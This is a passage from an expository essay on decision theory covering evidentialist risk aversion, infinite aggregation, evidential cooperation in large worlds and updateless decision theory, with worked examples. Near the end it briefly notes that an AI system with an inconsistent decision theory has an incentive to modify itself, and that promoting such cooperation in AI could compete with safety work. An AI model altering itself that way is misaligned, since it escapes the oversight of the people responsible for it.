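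Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, argues that this caution disappears for evidentialists making moral decisions. If Ines spins the wheel, she learns that many similar agents are spinning wheels too. Each spin is risky, but by the law of large numbers the average result of many independent spins is very likely close to 1.03 lives. So spinning is evidence that slightly more people will be saved overall. Older arguments against risk aversion, which Wilkinson discusses in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* (2022), rely on the many decisions one person makes over time, while the evidential argument relies on the decisions of many people.

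With a thousand perfectly correlated agents, counting Ines, the wheels have an expected utility of about 31.9 on the square-root measure, compared with 31.6 for a thousand certain rescues. Wilkinson says that a thousand is also enough on Buchak's theory, but with squared probabilities the wheels become the better option only at around 16,500 agents. Squaring the probabilities makes a gamble worth the average of the lower result from two independent runs.

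Ines's sister, who cares only about the people near her, still saves the one. The sisters therefore choose differently even though every distant agent shares Ines's values and faces the same problem. Correlation can change the order of Ines's options here because she is averse to risk about the total, whereas it could not in such a case when she ranked them by expected total value.

On the square-root measure, even a follower of CDT may spin the wheel. If 10,000 distant people will live whatever she does, she compares √10,001 with a 1 in 37 chance of √10,038 and a 36 in 37 chance of √10,000, and the wheel is very slightly better. On Buchak's theory with these weights, a known number of distant lives makes no such difference because it adds the same amount to both options. The correlation therefore does matter on that theory. Uncertainty about the distant lives could have a similar effect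 without EDT. Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) draws practical conclusions for utilitarians from uncertainty about the total welfare in the universe. It assumes only *stochastic dominance*, the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some.

### What Wilkinson's argument needs

For any finite number of correlated agents, some people would be cautious enough to still prefer the certain rescue. With some utility functions, such as the exponential 1 − a⁻ᵛ with *a* above 1, no finite number of repetitions changes the ranking. But if infinitely many correlated agents spin, the combined result is certain to be better than that of infinitely many safe rescues, given a suitable way to compare infinite totals. On every plausible theory of risk, a better outcome is preferable to a worse one when both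 are certain, so attitudes to risk no longer matter unless two options have exactly the same expected value. In that case, Wilkinson finds that the options usually cannot be compared.

The argument depends on distant lives counting as much as near ones and on their values adding up, at least approximately. Ines's choice must also be evidence about distant choices even after she has noticed her own motives. Wilkinson thinks it is, because similar agents both share her motives and respond to them as she does. Finally, anti-correlated agents must be a minority. Wilkinson infers that they are from the people Ines knows, who often choose differently from her, although her choosing an option isn't evidence that they won't choose it.

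Wilkinson thinks the same result follows even if Ines assigns a probability of only 0.001 to there being infinitely many correlated agents. A theory of risk can avoid this result if it caps utility or ignores small enough probabilities. But given how seriously cosmologists take an infinite universe, such a theory might have to value a 10% chance of an infinite gain less than a larger chance of a finite one, and Wilkinson thinks this theory would have bizarre implications in other cases.

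The results of the different gambles must also be sufficiently independent. If Ines's gamble pays off, that may be evidence that the same gamble pays off for others. Wilkinson relies on a version of the law of large numbers that allows for this, provided that the evidence fades to nothing as the distance between agents grows. It should fade for roulette wheels, but not for gambles that depend on a fact that is the same everywhere. Suppose Ines funds a reactor that will work only if an untested physical theory is true. Then either every such reactor in the universe will work or none will. More agents multiply the stakes without averaging out the risk, so an evidentialist can remain as cautious as she likes. Wilkinson's conclusion therefore seems to hold for risks that come from local luck, but not for uncertainty about how the world works.

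Wilkinson lets readers decide what to do with the result. Someone who finds it absurd to be neutral about risk when lives are at stake can treat the result as an argument against EDT.

### When the totals are infinite

Treutlein thinks a universe large enough for cooperation between distant agents is most likely infinite, although his model assumes a finite number of them. In an infinite universe, choices can't be compared by adding up their value. If infinitely many distant people have lives worth 1 unit each, their total is infinite whether Ines gives to the clinic or the library. If infinitely many others also have lives worth −1, the total is undefined. Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* (2011) calls the result "infinitarian paralysis", in which even causing a holocaust and preventing one are morally equal. *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe* argues that giving the slightest credence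 to such a universe ruins any method of choice that compares total expected consequences.

An infinite far total affects CDT as well. The far preference canceled when Ines could subtract the same far total from the value of both acts, but infinity minus infinity has no definite value. If she adds up everything she cares about, the clinic and the library have the same infinite value, so she is indifferent between them, while her sister still chooses the clinic. Her far preference therefore affects how she ranks the acts even under CDT, because it stops her other reasons from making a difference.

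Outcomes with infinite totals can still be compared by taking the difference at each location and then adding up the differences. Meacham, in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, imagines infinitely many babies with a welfare of 2, one of whom will drop to 1 if someone steals her candy. Total welfare is infinite either way, but comparing the outcomes baby by baby gives a difference of 1 for her and 0 for everyone else, so the theft makes things worse. In the same way, the clinic is ahead of the library by 3 in the near region and equal to it everywhere else, so the far preference cancels again.

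Under EDT, there can be infinitely many differences to add up. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation and risk*, notes that an agent whose acts can affect only a finite region may avoid the problem if she follows CDT but still face it if she follows EDT. The problem need not be serious if every distant agent is a perfect copy of Ines, because taking one box in Moral Newcomb is then good news everywhere and the differences add up to positive infinity. But if there are also infinitely many anti-correlated agents, taking one box is good news in infinitely many places and bad news in infinitely many others, so the sum depends on the order in which the differences are added.

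### Expected Catching Up

One natural order starts from where the agent is and moves outward. The philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed a rule of this kind, which MacAskill and colleagues call *Catching Up*. Take a series of larger and larger regions R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, all centered on the agent. One world is better than another if, from some region onward, it always contains more value within the region. Frank Arntzenius adapted the rule from worlds to acts by replacing value with expected value. On his version, *Expected Catching Up*, act *a* is better than act *b* if there is some *n* such that

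E(value in Rₘ | a) > E(value in Rₘ | b) for every m > n

where the expectations are conditional ones for a follower of EDT.

Suppose that in every large region, six agents in ten choose as Ines does and the other four choose the opposite. For simplicity, suppose also that each one-boxer saves ten people and each two-boxer saves one. If Ines takes one box, she should expect 6 × 10 + 4 × 1 = 64 lives saved for every ten agents. If she takes both, she should expect 6 × 1 + 4 × 10 = 46. Taking one box saves 18 more lives for every ten agents, and the total difference grows as the region expands, so one-boxing is again the better choice under EDT.

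In the wager, CDT's stakes remain at one life in every region, while EDT's grow without limit. At a 1% credence in EDT, a region with 56 agents is large enough to favor one box, and at one in a million it takes about 556,000. For any credence in EDT above zero, some region is large enough to favor one box, and every larger region favors it too. MacAskill and colleagues point out that the argument then no longer depends on a shared scale, because EDT's stakes eventually outweigh CDT's at any finite exchange rate between the theories. Wilkinson's argument about risk uses a similar rule called *Expansionism*, which requires the same result from every starting point.

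Rules of this kind make the ranking of acts depend on where people are, which conflicts with *Pareto*, the principle that if two worlds contain the same people and everyone is at least as well off in the first, the first is at least as good. Suppose we move people around in the outcomes of both acts without changing anyone's welfare. We group people by the agent who may save them, and place the groups so that, going outward from Ines, every ten groups include six for anti-correlated agents and four for correlated agents. This is possible because there are infinitely many agents of both kinds. Taking both boxes is now ahead by 18 for every ten agents, so Expected Catching Up favors one box before the move and two boxes after it. But the same people have the same welfare in each rearranged world as in the original, so by Pareto the two are equally good, and the ranking of the acts should not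 have changed.

Giving up the rule also has a drawback. MacAskill and colleagues cite Amanda Askell's 2018 result that Pareto, together with some other very plausible assumptions, leaves a great many pairs of infinite worlds incomparable, meaning that neither world is better and they are not equally good. For infinite worlds, MacAskill and colleagues therefore conclude only that people who want to avoid widespread incomparability will probably accept some view that supports the wager.

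Expected Catching Up also fails in an example that Wilkinson (2020) uses against a closely related rule. A new fuel will bring one boom and then permanent pollution. Generations continue forever and contain 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on people. The boom comes in the first generation with probability ½, in the second with probability ¼, in the third with probability ⅛, and so on. Everyone alive in the boom gains 2 units, and each later generation loses 1 unit in total. Whenever the boom comes, its benefit is finite and the losses after it are infinite, so using the fuel is certain to make the world worse. Yet Expected Catching Up recommends the fuel, because the expected effect is +1 for the first generation, +½ for the second, +¼ for the third, and positive for every later one. Wilkinson proposes taking expectations of the differences between whole worlds instead, which gives the right answer here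 but requires an existing ranking of worlds.

### What remains without such a rule

If Ines rejects every rule that depends on location in space, she can still compare outcomes person by person. That is enough for CDT, where her far preference cancels as before, and for EDT if every distant agent chooses as she does, since taking one box is then good news everywhere.

With infinitely many anti-correlated agents, EDT gives Ines no ranking of the two acts. Her sister, who counts only the lives near her, can still rank them by comparing 9.9 with 1.1. Ines's concern for distant people therefore leaves her without a ranking and without the figure for EDT's stakes that she needs in order to hedge. Her choice then depends on how she decides between options she cannot compare. She might fall back on CDT and take both boxes, or ignore distant people and choose as her sister does.

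She might also set aside the infinite possibilities, reasoning that they favor neither act, and decide using only the finite ones. If she has 1% credence in EDT and expects more than 1,025 agents whose choices are as weakly correlated with hers as before, she will take one box, again because of her far preference.

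## Cooperating with distant agents who have different values

If distant agents share Ines's values and face the same choice, correlation with them enlarges the differences between her options without changing how they rank. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) concerns distant agents who reason as she does but want different things. The proposal is that she should promote their values in her own region, because doing so is evidence that they will promote hers in theirs.

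### From a donation game to a large universe

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* begins with a game adapted from Hofstadter. A game master writes to 20 people who cannot communicate with each other. Each may answer C, which adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other 19, or D, which adds $5 to her own. Each cares only about her own bank balance, and the letter says that the game master picked them because they think alike about problems of this kind. Whatever the others answer, a player gets $5 more from D. But each player gets only $5 if all 20 answer D, and $38 if all answer C. Let ρ be how much more likely each other player is to answer C given that she answers C rather than D. Under EDT, she should answer C if 19 × $2 × ρ is more than $5, so ρ must be above about 0.13.

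Ines is in a similar game with agents beyond her horizon if four conditions hold. Some of them must think about cooperation much as she does, so that her choice is evidence about theirs. They must want different things than she does, because otherwise she could offer them only what she was going to do anyway. Each side must be able to advance the other's goals a lot within its own region while setting back its own goals only a little. And each must care about what happens in the other's region. In the donation game the organizer pays the players, but nothing travels between distant regions, so Ines gains from cooperation when places she will never see go better by her standards.

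In one of Oesterheld's examples, an agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can either reduce it by 1 more unit or help build a society whose members live happily, make art and do science, which is worth 100 units to distant agents who care about such things. Somewhere else, an agent who mainly values art and interesting events lives in a world full of interesting things, but also of wars, loneliness and blood sports that she could easily reduce. If the two reason alike, the first agent's decision to help build the society is evidence that the second will reduce the suffering. Although neither will ever hear of the other, each gives up a little and gains a lot by her own standards.

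Oesterheld does not expect this reasoning to matter much between people on Earth, because they usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide. He imagines a postal worker who can predict the answers in the donation game almost perfectly. As a player hands over her card marked C, he tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will answer D. Her own answer is now almost no evidence of theirs, so she has no reason left to answer C. Ines cannot get this kind of information about agents beyond the horizon.

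### Who has to care about the far region

Ines's sister also follows EDT. Suppose she is sure that distant agents will do whatever she does. She still gains nothing by cooperating, because she does not count it as a gain if beings in another galaxy stop suffering. She compares only the nearby effects of her two acts and chooses the one that best serves her values. Ines would choose the same way if she lost her preference about distant outcomes.

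The distant agents Ines hopes to benefit must also care about what happens outside their own regions. If a distant agent wants only to eat ice cream himself, nothing she does in her region can help him, however similar their reasoning. Oesterheld therefore lists concern for other parts of the universe as a precondition of cooperation. Neither side has to care about all regions equally. Ines might care ten times as much about her own region as about any other and still gain from an exchange if the terms are good enough.

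The distant agents must also accept this kind of reasoning. Oesterheld's general rule is that an agent who acts for a certain reason learns nothing from doing so about people who do not have that reason. But Ines does not have to know who the cooperators are. Suppose 99.99% of distant agents ignore such arguments, and her cooperation raises the probability that each of the rest cooperates by one percentage point. If the rest number a billion, she should expect 10 million more cooperators. She will also benefit many agents who do nothing for her, but this does not matter if she gives up little to benefit them.

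She also cannot profit by making an exception for herself. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who would like to conclude that the rational policy is to cooperate unless one's name is Dennis. He prefers that policy because it serves him. The other players have the same kind of reason to exempt themselves, so if his reasoning leads him to defect, he should expect theirs to lead them to defect too.

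### Two types of agent

Treutlein's example of two types of player shows when the exchange is worthwhile. Suppose one type cares about welfare, as Ines does, and the other about beauty. As before, a compromise produces 2 units for each type, while a player who serves only their own values produces 3 units for their own type and none for the other.

Now suppose Ines is certain that everyone will do as she does. There are *m* other players, each equally likely to be of either type. If she compromises, she gets 2 units from her own region and expects 2 from each of the others. If she serves her own values, she gets 3 from her own region, 3 from each other player of her type, and nothing from the rest, which averages 1.5 per player:

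compromise: 2 + 2m

own values: 3 + 1.5m

Compromise is better once *m* exceeds 2, and with a million others it is better by about half a million. Her sister counts only the first number on each line, so for her compromise always yields 2 and the alternative 3.

The two types need not be equally common. If a share *r* of the other players care about beauty, compromise is better when

m(3r − 1) > 1

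so even with unlimited numbers, more than a third of the players must have the other values. If they are rarer than that, Ines's compromise is mostly evidence that people who want what she wants will produce less of it. *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs*, an introduction to ECL, cautions that the effect of having more like-minded agents around depends on the model. The value one can offer to others probably grows with the diversity of what they want, and in some models this is enough to reverse the effect.

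### When like-minded agents correlate more strongly

Ines's choice is unlikely to be equally good evidence about everyone. Return to equal numbers of the two types, and write *s* for the correlation strength between her choice and that of a player of her own type, and *q* for the correlation strength with a player of the other type. Compared with serving her own values, a compromise by Ines has three consequences for her expected total. She loses 1 unit in her own region. Another sm/2 players of her type can be expected to compromise, each of whom produces 1 unit less of what she wants. And another qm/2 players of the other type can be expected to compromise, each of whom produces 2 units more. Compromise is better only if

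−1 − sm/2 + qm > 0

or, rearranged,

m(q − s/2) > 1

If *q* is no more than half of *s*, the left side is zero or negative, and no number of distant agents is enough to favor compromise. Suppose there are a million other players and *s* is 0.02. If *q* is 0.015, compromise is ahead by 4,999 units. If *q* is 0.009, it is behind by 1,001, and with ten million players it would be behind by 10,001. A large universe can therefore strengthen the case either for or against compromise.

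The factor of one half comes from the payoffs in the example. Suppose a compromise costs a player *c* by its own values and gives the other type *g*. The condition becomes

(m/2)(qg − sc) > c

In a large universe this holds whenever *q*/*s* is greater than *c*/*g*. For the agent who wants to reduce suffering, *c* is 1 and *g* is 100, so cooperation is worthwhile even if her correlation with agents of the other type is only a little over one hundredth of her correlation with agents of her own type. Weak correlations across values therefore rule out exchanges in which each side gains about as much as it gives up, but not those in which each side gains far more.

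Oesterheld gives two reasons to think a negative *q* is unlikely to matter much. First, he thinks agents who reason as Ines does and then do the opposite must be rare, since evolution would hardly favor them. His second reason is mathematical and uses *covariance*, a measure of how far two quantities vary together. If *n* agents each either cooperate or do not, the variance of the number who cooperate cannot be negative, so the average covariance between two of them cannot be below −1/(4(n − 1)), though it can be as high as 1/4. Added up over all the others, an average agent's covariances can be as high as (n − 1)/4 but never lower than −1/4. He suggests that, unless Ines has reason to think she is special, only her positive correlations could matter enormously.

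This argument is less reassuring when the agents have different values. Suppose there are two camps of equal size, each perfectly correlated within itself and perfectly anti-correlated with the other. An average agent's covariances then add up to exactly −1/4, the lowest value the bound allows, but large positive terms mostly cancel large negative ones in that sum. By the inequality above, with *s* at 1 and *q* at −1, compromise would do worse by 1 + 1.5m. There is no particular reason to believe such camps exist, but the bound does not exclude them, so any argument against a negative *q* has to depend on what kinds of reasoners are likely to exist.

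### Giving a small share

Players may be able to give the other type's values as much or as little as they like. In a further model, Treutlein lets each type divide its resources between both value systems, with diminishing returns to each. Suppose that giving a value system *x* of one's resources produces √x units for it. Let *p* be the probability that any other player is of the other type, and suppose that both types give the same share *x* to each other. In a large universe, where a player can neglect its own region, its expected utility per player is

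(1 − p)√(1 − x) + p√x

The table shows the share that maximizes this and the gain over giving nothing. The last two columns use the natural logarithm of one plus a quantity instead of its square root, and assume each player has 1,000 units of resources.

| Probability that another player is of the other type | Best share, square root | Gain, square root | Best share, logarithm | Gain, logarithm |
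|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1/2** | 50% | 41% | 50% | 80% |
| **1/4** | 10% | 5.4% | 25% | 22.5% |
| **1/10** | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 5.9% |

With square-root returns, the gain falls roughly with the square of *p*. Treutlein calls this a "double decrease", a term from the researcher Stuart Armstrong. A player who becomes less confident that others have the other values expects fewer agents to serve hers in return. She and they should also give each other less, which reduces the gain further. With logarithmic returns, the first few units do so much good that the gain falls more slowly. Treutlein connects this case with Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", in which resources are so abundant that nearly everyone can get most of what they want.

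The same calculation applies when the two types are equally common but *q* is smaller than *s*. If *q* is a third of *s*, the best share to give under square-root returns is 10%, as in the second row. In the earlier example, with its fixed 2 and 3, a *q* that low ruled out cooperation for any *m*. The answer differs here because agents can give a small share, and the first resources given do the most good.

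### Agreeing without talking

Ines also has to know which compromise her choice is evidence of. In the two-type example, either everyone serves their own values or everyone compromises, and both outcomes are dependency equilibria in Spohn's sense. When resources are divisible, there are a great many such equilibria, and they divide the gains differently.

Some compromises produce less of what the parties value than they could. Suppose that Ines, at the margin, gives up 1 unit of welfare to produce 1 unit of beauty, while someone in another galaxy gives up 1 unit of welfare to produce 3. If Ines produced one more unit of welfare and the other agent one less, total welfare would stay the same and there would be 2 more units of beauty. Treutlein proves that if values are additive and the available trade-offs vary smoothly, a compromise leaves no room for such improvements only if all the players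 maximize the same weighted sum of everyone's values. Oesterheld had also concluded that cooperators should adopt a common sum, but it is difficult to decide what weights to use.

Oesterheld suggested scaling each agent's values so that they vary equally across the possible outcomes. Treutlein objects that this rule can leave an agent worse off than if it had not cooperated. In his counterexample, one player can give up 1 unit to provide another with 3. The second player's best act by its own values is also the best for the first player, so it has nothing more to offer in return. The two players' values vary equally over the four possible outcomes, so maximizing the sum of their values requires the first player to make the sacrifice. Treutlein thinks that a rational player who foresees a loss will not cooperate.

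He prefers to choose the compromise directly, using bargaining theory. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the outcome that maximizes the product of the players' gains over a *disagreement point*, which is the outcome if they reach no agreement. Suppose Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5, each in their own region. Each unit spent on Alice's values produces 1 unit of utility for her. Spending *y* on Bob's values in either region produces √(2y) for him, so his returns diminish separately in each region. If each spends everything on their own values, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. In the Nash solution, each spends about 1.85 on Bob's values and the rest on Alice's, which gives Alice about 11.31 and Bob about 3.84. Both gain because the first units Alice spends on Bob's values do more for him than the last units he was spending at home.

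Although no one in ECL bargains, Treutlein thinks the Nash bargaining solution may still apply because it may be a *Schelling point*, an option that people who cannot communicate pick because they expect one another to pick it. A few simple principles single out this solution, such as the principle that removing options the players would not have chosen does not change the outcome. If Ines finds these principles persuasive and adopts the solution they imply, similar agents elsewhere may well do the same. Treutlein admits that this is a judgment about psychology that he has not derived from any game.

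The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a rival to the Nash solution, gives all players the same fraction of the most they could have gained. Suppose two players with identical values and a third with different values have 1 unit of surplus to divide between the two value systems. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution oddly gives half to each value system, as though the pair were one person, while the Nash solution gives two thirds to the pair's values. This difference is significant for agents who differ in how common their values are.

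Bargaining theory also assumes that everyone knows what would happen without an agreement, but distant agents may not share an idea of what counts as doing nothing. Suppose one agent has three options: keep $1, keep it and also send Ines $1 at no cost to himself, or give it up and send her $10. He may regard just keeping the $1 as neutral, while she regards the free gift as the least he would do anyway. They will then disagree about how generous each option is. Treutlein considers two candidates for the disagreement point, the outcome if no agreement is reached. Agents could all serve their own values, or they could choose whatever would most improve their bargaining positions. The second candidate involves threats and can leave an agent worse off than with no cooperation at all. Treutlein thinks coercion should be irrelevant among agents who never exchange threats, but he does not rule out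 that it matters.

Subgroups might also do better by cooperating only among themselves. Treutlein proves that when values are additive, there is always a compromise that no subgroup would want to leave, under a particular assumption about how the remaining players would respond. The assumption is that, of the efficient ways to serve their own values, they would choose the one that is worst for the subgroup. If they would go back to choosing independently instead, there may be no such compromise. Two players can serve each other in ways that a third dislikes, leaving the third worse off than if nobody had cooperated, and compensating the third player may lead others to leave.

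This concern for stability conflicts with Oesterheld's claim that this kind of cooperation needs no reciprocity. He argues that Ines should help cooperators who can never do anything for her values, because her help is evidence that other agents, whom she can't help, will help her. Treutlein thinks that a fair compromise should not give much to players who contribute very little, since the others could gain by excluding them. Bargaining theory can't settle who is right, because that depends on whether Ines's decision correlates with a general policy of helping when it requires little sacrifice or with a narrower policy of helping only those who contribute.

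### Would the correlated agents want different things?

The strongest objection to ECL is that *q* may be far below *s*, as it plausibly is in DiGiovanni's model of decision-making. He doubts that ECL can guide the actions of humans or early AI systems, and thinks it probably cannot guide advanced superintelligences either.

In a June 2023 essay, Jim Buhler argues in detail for a similar conclusion. He accepts that people should in theory engage in ECL, but denies that this should change what they do. He argues that two agents' decisions can be linked only if both agents follow decision theories that take such links into account, process information in similar ways, and have seen compatible evidence. The last two requirements are very demanding because human beliefs are so unstable. A person may react differently to the same argument after lunch, or when someone with a different voice or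 status presents it. Buhler concludes that even the decisions of one person on different days may not be linked.

The agents most likely to pass such a strict test are those with origins similar to Ines's, and so with similar values. Buhler compares them to animals. When two animals look and behave exactly alike, it is usually because they share an ancestor, although unrelated species sometimes evolve the same features. An alien could likewise arrive at Ines's way of deciding from a completely different starting point, but Buhler thinks this is even less likely than such convergence between species.

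Buhler allows that some agents linked to Ines will have different values, but argues that she could not predict what those values are. Oesterheld treats the values of correlated agents as roughly representative of all agents who accept superrational cooperation, and thinks biological and cultural evolution give us at least weak evidence about what that wider group values. Buhler replies that only agents who reached Ines's way of thinking by particular, narrow paths will be linked to her, and that it would be surprising if agents were equally likely to take those paths whatever their values. If Ines guesses wrong, she gives up something she wants for the sake of values that none of her counterparts hold.

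Buhler's requirements look harsher than they are because, for simplicity, he treats decisions as either linked or not. If a bad mood changes Ines's answer one day in three, her choice is still evidence about her counterparts, though weaker. This helps the defender of ECL only to a limited extent, because *q* has to be large compared with *s*, and noise of this kind probably lowers both.

Buhler also concedes that even if only a very small fraction of linked agents have different values, there might be so many of them that the gains are still large. By the inequality for fixed options, this is wrong when an exchange is close to even, because more agents then only multiply a loss. It is right when players can give very small shares and returns diminish steeply. With square-root returns and *p* at 1/10, the gain is only 0.6%, but 0.6% of the worth of a vast number of regions is a great deal.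 Ines would still need to know which values to give that small share to.

### Replies to the value-sharing objection

How closely *q* follows *s* depends on which decision Ines has in mind. If she is deciding whether to spend part of a hospital's budget on its garden, hardly anyone beyond the horizon faces the same question, and those who do are probably much like her. Defenders of ECL therefore ask her to consider the more abstract choice of whether to commit to serving the combined values of everyone who makes the same commitment. Agents with very different values and options could all face that choice, and they would all have the same reason to make the commitment, because each would get more of what it wants. Oesterheld makes the related point that someone can follow EDT with almost any values, so a link through decision theory should extend far beyond those who closely resemble her.

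This is a serious reply, and under it *q* might come close to *s*. But it assumes that the commitment is natural enough for very different minds to think of it, that they can make and keep it, and that they are in similar positions when they do. None of these assumptions is obviously true. A welfarist who expects most cooperators to be welfarists has much less reason to commit than someone whose values are rare, so their positions differ. And a commitment to serve values that nobody can identify is worth little to those who hold them, which lowers *g*.

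Another difficulty is that Ines learns about the other agents while she deliberates. Suppose a distant agent resembles her in every respect except that it has never heard of ECL. If she cooperates because of ECL, her choice is poor evidence about what that agent will do. To find out which agents' choices hers is evidence about, she has to ask which of them are working through this same argument, and they have to ask the same about her. Treutlein thinks she therefore cannot work out the conditional probabilities before she chooses, because she is already partly choosing while she works them out. He sees no principled distinction here between ECL and *acausal trade*, in which agents reach an agreement by predicting or simulating one another. He expects acausal trade to be feasible only for superhuman AI systems. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft, wrote that this problem is close to his reasons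 for doubting that ECL has practical implications for humans.

The exchange could also run in a circle among civilizations, as it did among Ines, Bob and Carol in Finnveden's case. Suppose that welfarists' choices are evidence about those of beauty lovers, whose choices are evidence about those of knowledge seekers, whose choices are evidence about those of welfarists. No two of these types' choices are evidence about each other, but all three types can gain if each serves the values of the type before it in the circle. So a lack of two-way correlation between people with different values does not by itself rule out cooperation. The objection still applies in full if nearly all the evidential links, in either direction, are between agents who want the same things.

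If Ines's cooperation makes each of a billion agents slightly more likely to cooperate, and their choices are otherwise mostly independent, she can be confident that many more will cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to drawing balls from a box of a million, where each draw has a one in a thousand chance of being blue. If the draws are independent, the box almost certainly contains many blue balls. ECL would be a gamble on a tiny probability if Ines's choice were instead probably linked to nobody's, with only a tiny chance of being linked to everybody's.

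### What it would change

Oesterheld recommends that people promote ordinary, causal cooperation, moral pluralism, and moral reflection. He also thinks they should try to ensure that their descendants, who will be better at finding out what distant agents value, take part in evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). Most of these recommendations have other arguments in their favor. His most distinctive recommendation is that people do less to spread their own values at the expense of other values.

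Suppose Ines, a welfarist, can run a campaign that wins people over from beauty to welfare. It is worth 3 units by her values and -3 units by those of beauty lovers. Suppose also that there are a million other players, half of each type, who all choose as she does. If everyone campaigns for their own values, the efforts of the 500,001 welfarists and 500,000 beauty lovers nearly cancel, leaving welfarists a net gain of 3 units. If everyone instead spends the same effort on something that produces 1 unit for each type, both types gain about a million units. Under CDT, Ines would campaign, because she would compare only the effects of her own choice, 3 units against 1.

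The value-sharing objection applies here with the same threshold as before. If Ines switches from her campaign to the shared project, she loses 2 units in her own region. She also loses 2 for each additional welfarist who switches and gains 4 for each additional beauty lover who does. With correlation strengths *s* and *q*, the shared project is better only if m(2q − s) is greater than 2. If *q* is no more than half of *s*, she should keep campaigning however large the universe is.

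AI is relevant here because future systems may decide what happens in Earth's region for a very long time. Treutlein notes that if the possible gains are vast, it matters more that AI systems share humanity's considered views about decision theory and ECL. He adds that promoting ECL could backfire by worsening other risks from advanced AI. Some proponents think that making future AI systems more likely to cooperate in this way is the main thing people can do about ECL now, and that there may be no later chance. Others might reasonably worry that this work competes with making those systems safe. Finnveden's *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* lists other possible changes in conduct, which he describes only as plausibly important.

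Nobody in this literature claims to be able to calculate the ideal compromise. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* calls it "much too noisy and effortful" to consult a detailed model of everyone's values for each decision. (MSR, for multiverse-wide superrationality, is the older name for ECL.) It proposes rules of thumb instead, such as benefiting other cooperators' values considerably when that requires little sacrifice, and not harming those values for small gains. This rule favors exchanges in which *g* is much larger than *c*, which remain worthwhile even if *q* is well below *s*. It does not help Ines with most controversial questions. Oesterheld grants, in a passage that Buhler quotes, that it seems impractical to work out whether ECL favors or opposes mass surveillance, abortion or the death penalty.

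Most proponents have little confidence in these conclusions. Oesterheld calls his central thesis an extraordinary claim and says he wrote more to show how one could investigate the questions than to defend his answers. Buhler quotes Lukas Gloor, who has written introductions to ECL, as wondering whether humans can get enough of the details right to gain anything. The critics are also tentative. Buhler says he stated his views more strongly than he held them, and that his essay may not reflect what he thinks now. DiGiovanni believes his criticism basically holds up but doesn't consider the matter very important compared with other questions. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Oesterheld's paper, still maintains a list of work on ECL but states there that ECL is not currently a research priority.

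## Updateless choice and branches that did not happen

The distant agents Ines might cooperate with exist, or may exist for all she knows, but updateless decision theory (UDT) can also make her choice depend on events she knows never happened. Once a coin has landed tails, nothing she does will affect what would have followed if it had landed heads, so the heads branch is in her far region, just as a galaxy beyond the horizon is.

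### Counterfactual mugging

The standard case comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A predictor Ines knows to be honest tells her he has tossed a fair coin. It landed tails, so he is asking her for $100. If it had landed heads, he would have given her $10,000, but only if he had predicted that she would pay the $100 on tails. She learns all this after the toss, and she will never meet him again.

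| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Ines would pay on tails** | gains $10,000 | loses $100 |
| **Ines would refuse on tails** | $0 | $0 |

Judged from before the toss, paying is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

and refusing is worth nothing. But the coin has already landed tails, and in that column paying only loses $100.

Ines refuses to pay under both CDT and EDT. Evidential reasoning helped her in Newcomb's problem because she did not know what was in box B, so her choice could be evidence about it. Here she already knows that there is no $10,000, so paying cannot be evidence that there is. According to the LessWrong entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, followers of either theory would still see the value of agreeing to pay if asked before the toss. The entry adds that an AI system with this inconsistency has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky.

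Nesov rules out two simple reasons for Ines to pay. She could not have signed a contract that fines her for refusing, because she had not heard of the game. She also cannot justify paying as a benefit to people in a parallel world. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a coin toss might land each way in some real branch, but Nesov stipulates that this coin lands tails in nearly all of them. If she pays, she does so for a branch she has no reason to think is real.

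### Choosing outputs, and then policies

Wei Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory* five months after Nesov's post, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. He asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S, which receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data and must return an output Y. S chooses by working out what would follow if it returned Y on X rather than some other output. Any program that runs S, or another algorithm that always gives the same outputs as S, on X as one of its steps would receive Y and continue accordingly. Dai treats the physical universe as such a program, so the agent's preferences about the world become preferences about how a program runs.

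The agent is usually unsure which program describes its universe, so it starts with a list of candidates. Let E stand for a complete account of how every program on the list runs. The agent's utility function U gives a value to E as a whole. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes M(X, Y, E) for the agent's probability that the programs would run as E describes if it returned Y on input X. The agent then returns the Y with the highest

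EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

where the sum runs over all the possible accounts E. The agent never strikes out the programs that conflict with what it has observed. Its observation X matters only because it settles which of its outputs is at issue.

In the mugging, the list holds a heads program and a tails program. If S returns "pay" when asked, the agent loses $100 in the tails program. It also gains $10,000 in the heads program, because the predictor there works out what S would return if asked. The agent counts both effects, so it pays. Even if the predictor is imperfect, paying is better whenever the correlation strength ρ between the agent's policy and the prediction is above 0.01, since ρ × $10,000 is then greater than $100.

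M is short for "mathematical intuition". Dai left open how an agent could acquire one and how to translate preferences about people and things into preferences about programs.

Dai revised the theory in 2010. In a passage that *UDT1.01* (2024) quotes, he explains that he had assumed an agent who picks the best output for each input would end up with the best overall strategy, until he found an apparent counterexample. In it, two copies of an agent wake up in rooms numbered 1 and 2. Each must say A or B, and each gets $10 if their answers differ. To find the best answer for room 1, the agent needs to know what it would say in room 2, but it has not worked that out either. Nothing favors A over B, so both copies may well say A and get nothing.

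An agent who follows the revised version, UDT1.1, first sets its input aside. It compares entire policies *f* by

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

An updateless agent might choose the policy "A in room 1, B in room 2" before checking its room number. Both copies of the agent run the same code, so they choose the same policy. McAllister notes that an agent who remembers its policy never has to calculate an expected utility again.

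### When the other branch makes no difference

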